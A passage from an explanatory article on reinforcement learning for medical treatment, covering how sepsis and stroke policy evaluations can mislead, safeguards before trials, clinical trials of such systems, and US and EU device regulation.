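If the differences were unrelated to survival, the score would be about 50%. For both drugs together, the policy scored 60.0%, compared with 51.2% for the earlier learned policy. The same policy trained without the learned constraint scored 58.9%, so the constraint added only 1.1 percentage points, less than the variation between repeated runs. It added more for vasopressors alone, raising the score from 62.5% to 65.2%. With a different training algorithm, the policy scored 57.9% using limits written by the language model GPT-4 and 54.5% using the learned constraint.

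The third step is ambiguous because the differences can be negative. Suppose a policy gives everyone a dose of 0.05. Doctors gave 0 and 0.1 to two patients who survived, and 0.6 and 0.9 to two who died. The differences are 0.05, −0.05, −0.55 and −0.85. Sorting them as written, starting with the most negative, puts the two deaths first and gives a score of 0%. If the researchers ignored the signs, the two survivors would come first and the score would be 100%.

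The published formula keeps the signs, but according to the description, the first half contains the patients for whom the policy was closest to the doctor. The results suggest that the researchers ignored the signs. The policy with hand-written limits, which gave almost no vasopressor, scored 59.9% on that drug. If the researchers had kept the signs, the patients on the highest doses would have come first, and since those patients die more often, the policy should have scored below 50%.

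Ignoring the signs is sensible, but it lets a policy of withholding a drug beat chance by almost ten points. Patients who received little vasopressor were generally less ill, so a policy that gives none matches what doctors did for patients who were likely to survive anyway. Gottesman and colleagues had described this flaw six years earlier. Researchers then plotted death rates against the gap between recommended and actual doses and treated a low point at zero as a sign of a good policy, but random and no-treatment policies produced much the same curves.

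### When the reward measures how ill patients were

A policy can pass more careful tests and still appear successful because of differences in how sick the patients were. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drugs that prevent blood clots in 44,894 stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. The hand-written reward was based mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

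Importance sampling was no use, because the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the patients, or about 94. Rhee used *fitted Q-evaluation* instead, which trains a model to predict the return from following the new policy. It does so by repeatedly fitting

Q(s, a) = r + γ × average of Q(s′, a′)

where the average is over the treatments a′ that the new policy might choose next. This avoids multiplying many ratios together, but relies on the model to predict the effects of treatments that doctors seldom used.

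The learned policy appeared to beat doctors by 0.0069, a barely significant result (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the gain to 0.0101, which looked much more convincing (p = 0.0002). Rhee then used another model to predict each patient's outcome and early deterioration from their condition on admission, and subtracted those predictions from the actual values. The gain shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer significant (p = 0.291).

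Subtracting a number fixed at admission shouldn't change the comparison. Both policies start with the same patients, so both lose the same amount, much as potential shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The shrinkage therefore suggests that the evaluation model had counted severity as an effect of treatment. Rhee's corrected reward also dropped separate terms for death and good recovery, and may have removed about a quarter of any real benefit, so these results don't rule out a small improvement.

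A standard check for unrecorded causes missed the problem. By that check, only a very strong unrecorded cause could have explained away the larger gain, but severity was recorded in this study and entered the analysis through the reward.

In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) checked the weights using the same kind of sepsis data as the AI Clinician. If the weights are right, groups of patients who received different treatments should look alike after weighting. On held-out patients, however, weighting stopped improving the match after the second of up to 18 steps, and some later weights grew too large for the computer to represent. Capping the weights appeared to improve the match only because it gave almost every patient the same weight, which is equivalent to not weighting at all. Spear and colleagues conclude that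 either the existing sepsis studies are biased or the check fails for long treatments. In both cases, nobody has shown that those studies' results are robust.

### Safeguards before a trial

A policy is easier to evaluate if it stays close to what doctors already do and offers several options with probabilities instead of a single answer. Gottesman and colleagues recommend both. In the ten-step example, if the policy chooses its preferred treatment 75% of the time and the alternative 25%, the expected effective sample size for 5,000 patients rises from about five to about 540. The estimate then applies only to this mix of treatments, so a hospital shouldn't use it to justify giving the preferred treatment every time.

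Other safeguards limit what the policy can recommend. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) used data from 1,118 admissions of Covid-19 patients in the Netherlands to develop policies for ventilator pressure and oxygen settings. While a patient was on the ventilator, the policies could change each setting by at most one level per hourly step. This prevents sudden jumps, but a policy could still move from one extreme to the other over several hours.

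They also tested whether a policy still looked good when the reward changed. They trained policies with six different balances between short-term measures, such as blood oxygen, and final outcomes, such as survival. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well under the reward used to train them. When they scored those under the other five rewards, 44% were suboptimal. This test should be especially useful to teams with an inferred reward, because they could score a policy under several rewards that fit the records equally well. Like hedging across rewards, the test can't help if all the rewards share the same mistake.

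Rhee proposes a six-part checklist: confirm the result with fitted Q-evaluation, check that enough patients received the recommended treatments, test for unrecorded causes, test for severity in the reward, repeat the analysis without reinforcement learning, and see whether the result holds in subgroups. The checklist comes from one registry and still needs testing elsewhere. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer*, argue that choosing the reward is the main bottleneck in clinical reinforcement learning, and that researchers should publish and benchmark rewards as contributions in their own right.

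Even with these checks, a doctor still needs to read the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients, a mistake an intensive care doctor would spot quickly. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm had no evidence that minimal treatment would be worse.

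### Trials with doctors and patients

The next step is usually a *silent trial*, in which the software makes recommendations for current patients but staff don't see them. This can reveal problems that may not be apparent in old records, such as blood results arriving too late to be useful. It can't show whether the recommendations help patients, because doctors still choose every treatment without seeing them.

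Researchers can also show recommendations to doctors without involving patients. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe two drugs for patients described on a screen. Seeing an AI system's suggested doses changed what the doctors prescribed, and adding a simple explanation made no further difference. A bad recommendation could therefore affect care even when a doctor makes the final decision.

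Researchers have tested some reinforcement learning policies on patients. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested recommended insulin doses on 16 patients, whose average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The trial had no control group, so it doesn't show that the policy did better than ordinary care. The researchers defined the reward themselves, based on blood glucose.

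The randomised evidence is better for advice than for drugs. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* describes a 24-week trial in 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. One group received daily text messages chosen by an algorithm to encourage walking, another received random messages, and a third received only a weekly question about mood. Daily steps rose by 19% in the first group, compared with 1.6% with random messages and 3.9% with the weekly question. The reward was again hand-written, using step counts. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a larger trial with unpaid volunteers and reports that earlier studies of this kind had at most hundreds of participants and often paid them.

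Reinforcement learning has also been used to adjust the difficulty of virtual-reality exercises for stroke patients. *Machine learning-based adaptive personalization in virtual reality stroke rehabilitation* reviews eight such studies. In one, the area patients could reach in the virtual exercise grew by 97% over 20 sessions. In another, the system moved targets according to how the patient's arm moved, and the therapist defined the reward.

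These are much easier problems than treating sepsis. An unhelpful text message does little harm, so the algorithm can learn by trying different messages, and the step count shows within a day whether a message worked. In intensive care, the outcome may not be known for weeks and may depend on hundreds of decisions.

None of the rewards identified in these trials was inferred from demonstrations. The studies that did infer rewards or limits tested them on records and in simulators.

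A trial to settle the question for sepsis would have to be large. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, 21% of patients died within 90 days. A trial would need about 12,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 19%. If doctors followed only half of the advice that differed from their own plans, the benefit might also halve, and the trial would need about 50,000 patients. Detecting a fall to 16% would take only about 1,900.

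### What regulators require

The rules depend on whether the software counts as a medical device. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software from that category if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information such as patient records, and it must advise health professionals. It must also let those professionals review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

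A neural network that recommends vasopressor doses would probably fail the last condition, because a doctor with a deteriorating patient can't retrace how it combined dozens of measurements. If it reads signals directly from a bedside monitor, it may fail the first as well. Its developer would then usually need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. A trial of a device that could seriously harm patients also needs advance approval from both the FDA and an ethics board.

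Updates can also need authorisation. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes when it authorises a device, but a significant change outside the plan needs a new review. Retraining a policy on a different reward would probably count as a significant change, since it could alter the recommended dose for every patient.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 bases its requirements on the harm a wrong recommendation could do. Software that informs treatment decisions normally falls at least into class IIa, the lower of two medium-risk classes. If an error could cause death or irreversible harm, as it could in sepsis, the software belongs in the highest class. An independent body must assess software in either class before it goes on sale. Neither US nor EU device rules require developers to infer the reward or to write it by hand, but a developer who infers it must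 still show that the resulting doses are safe.
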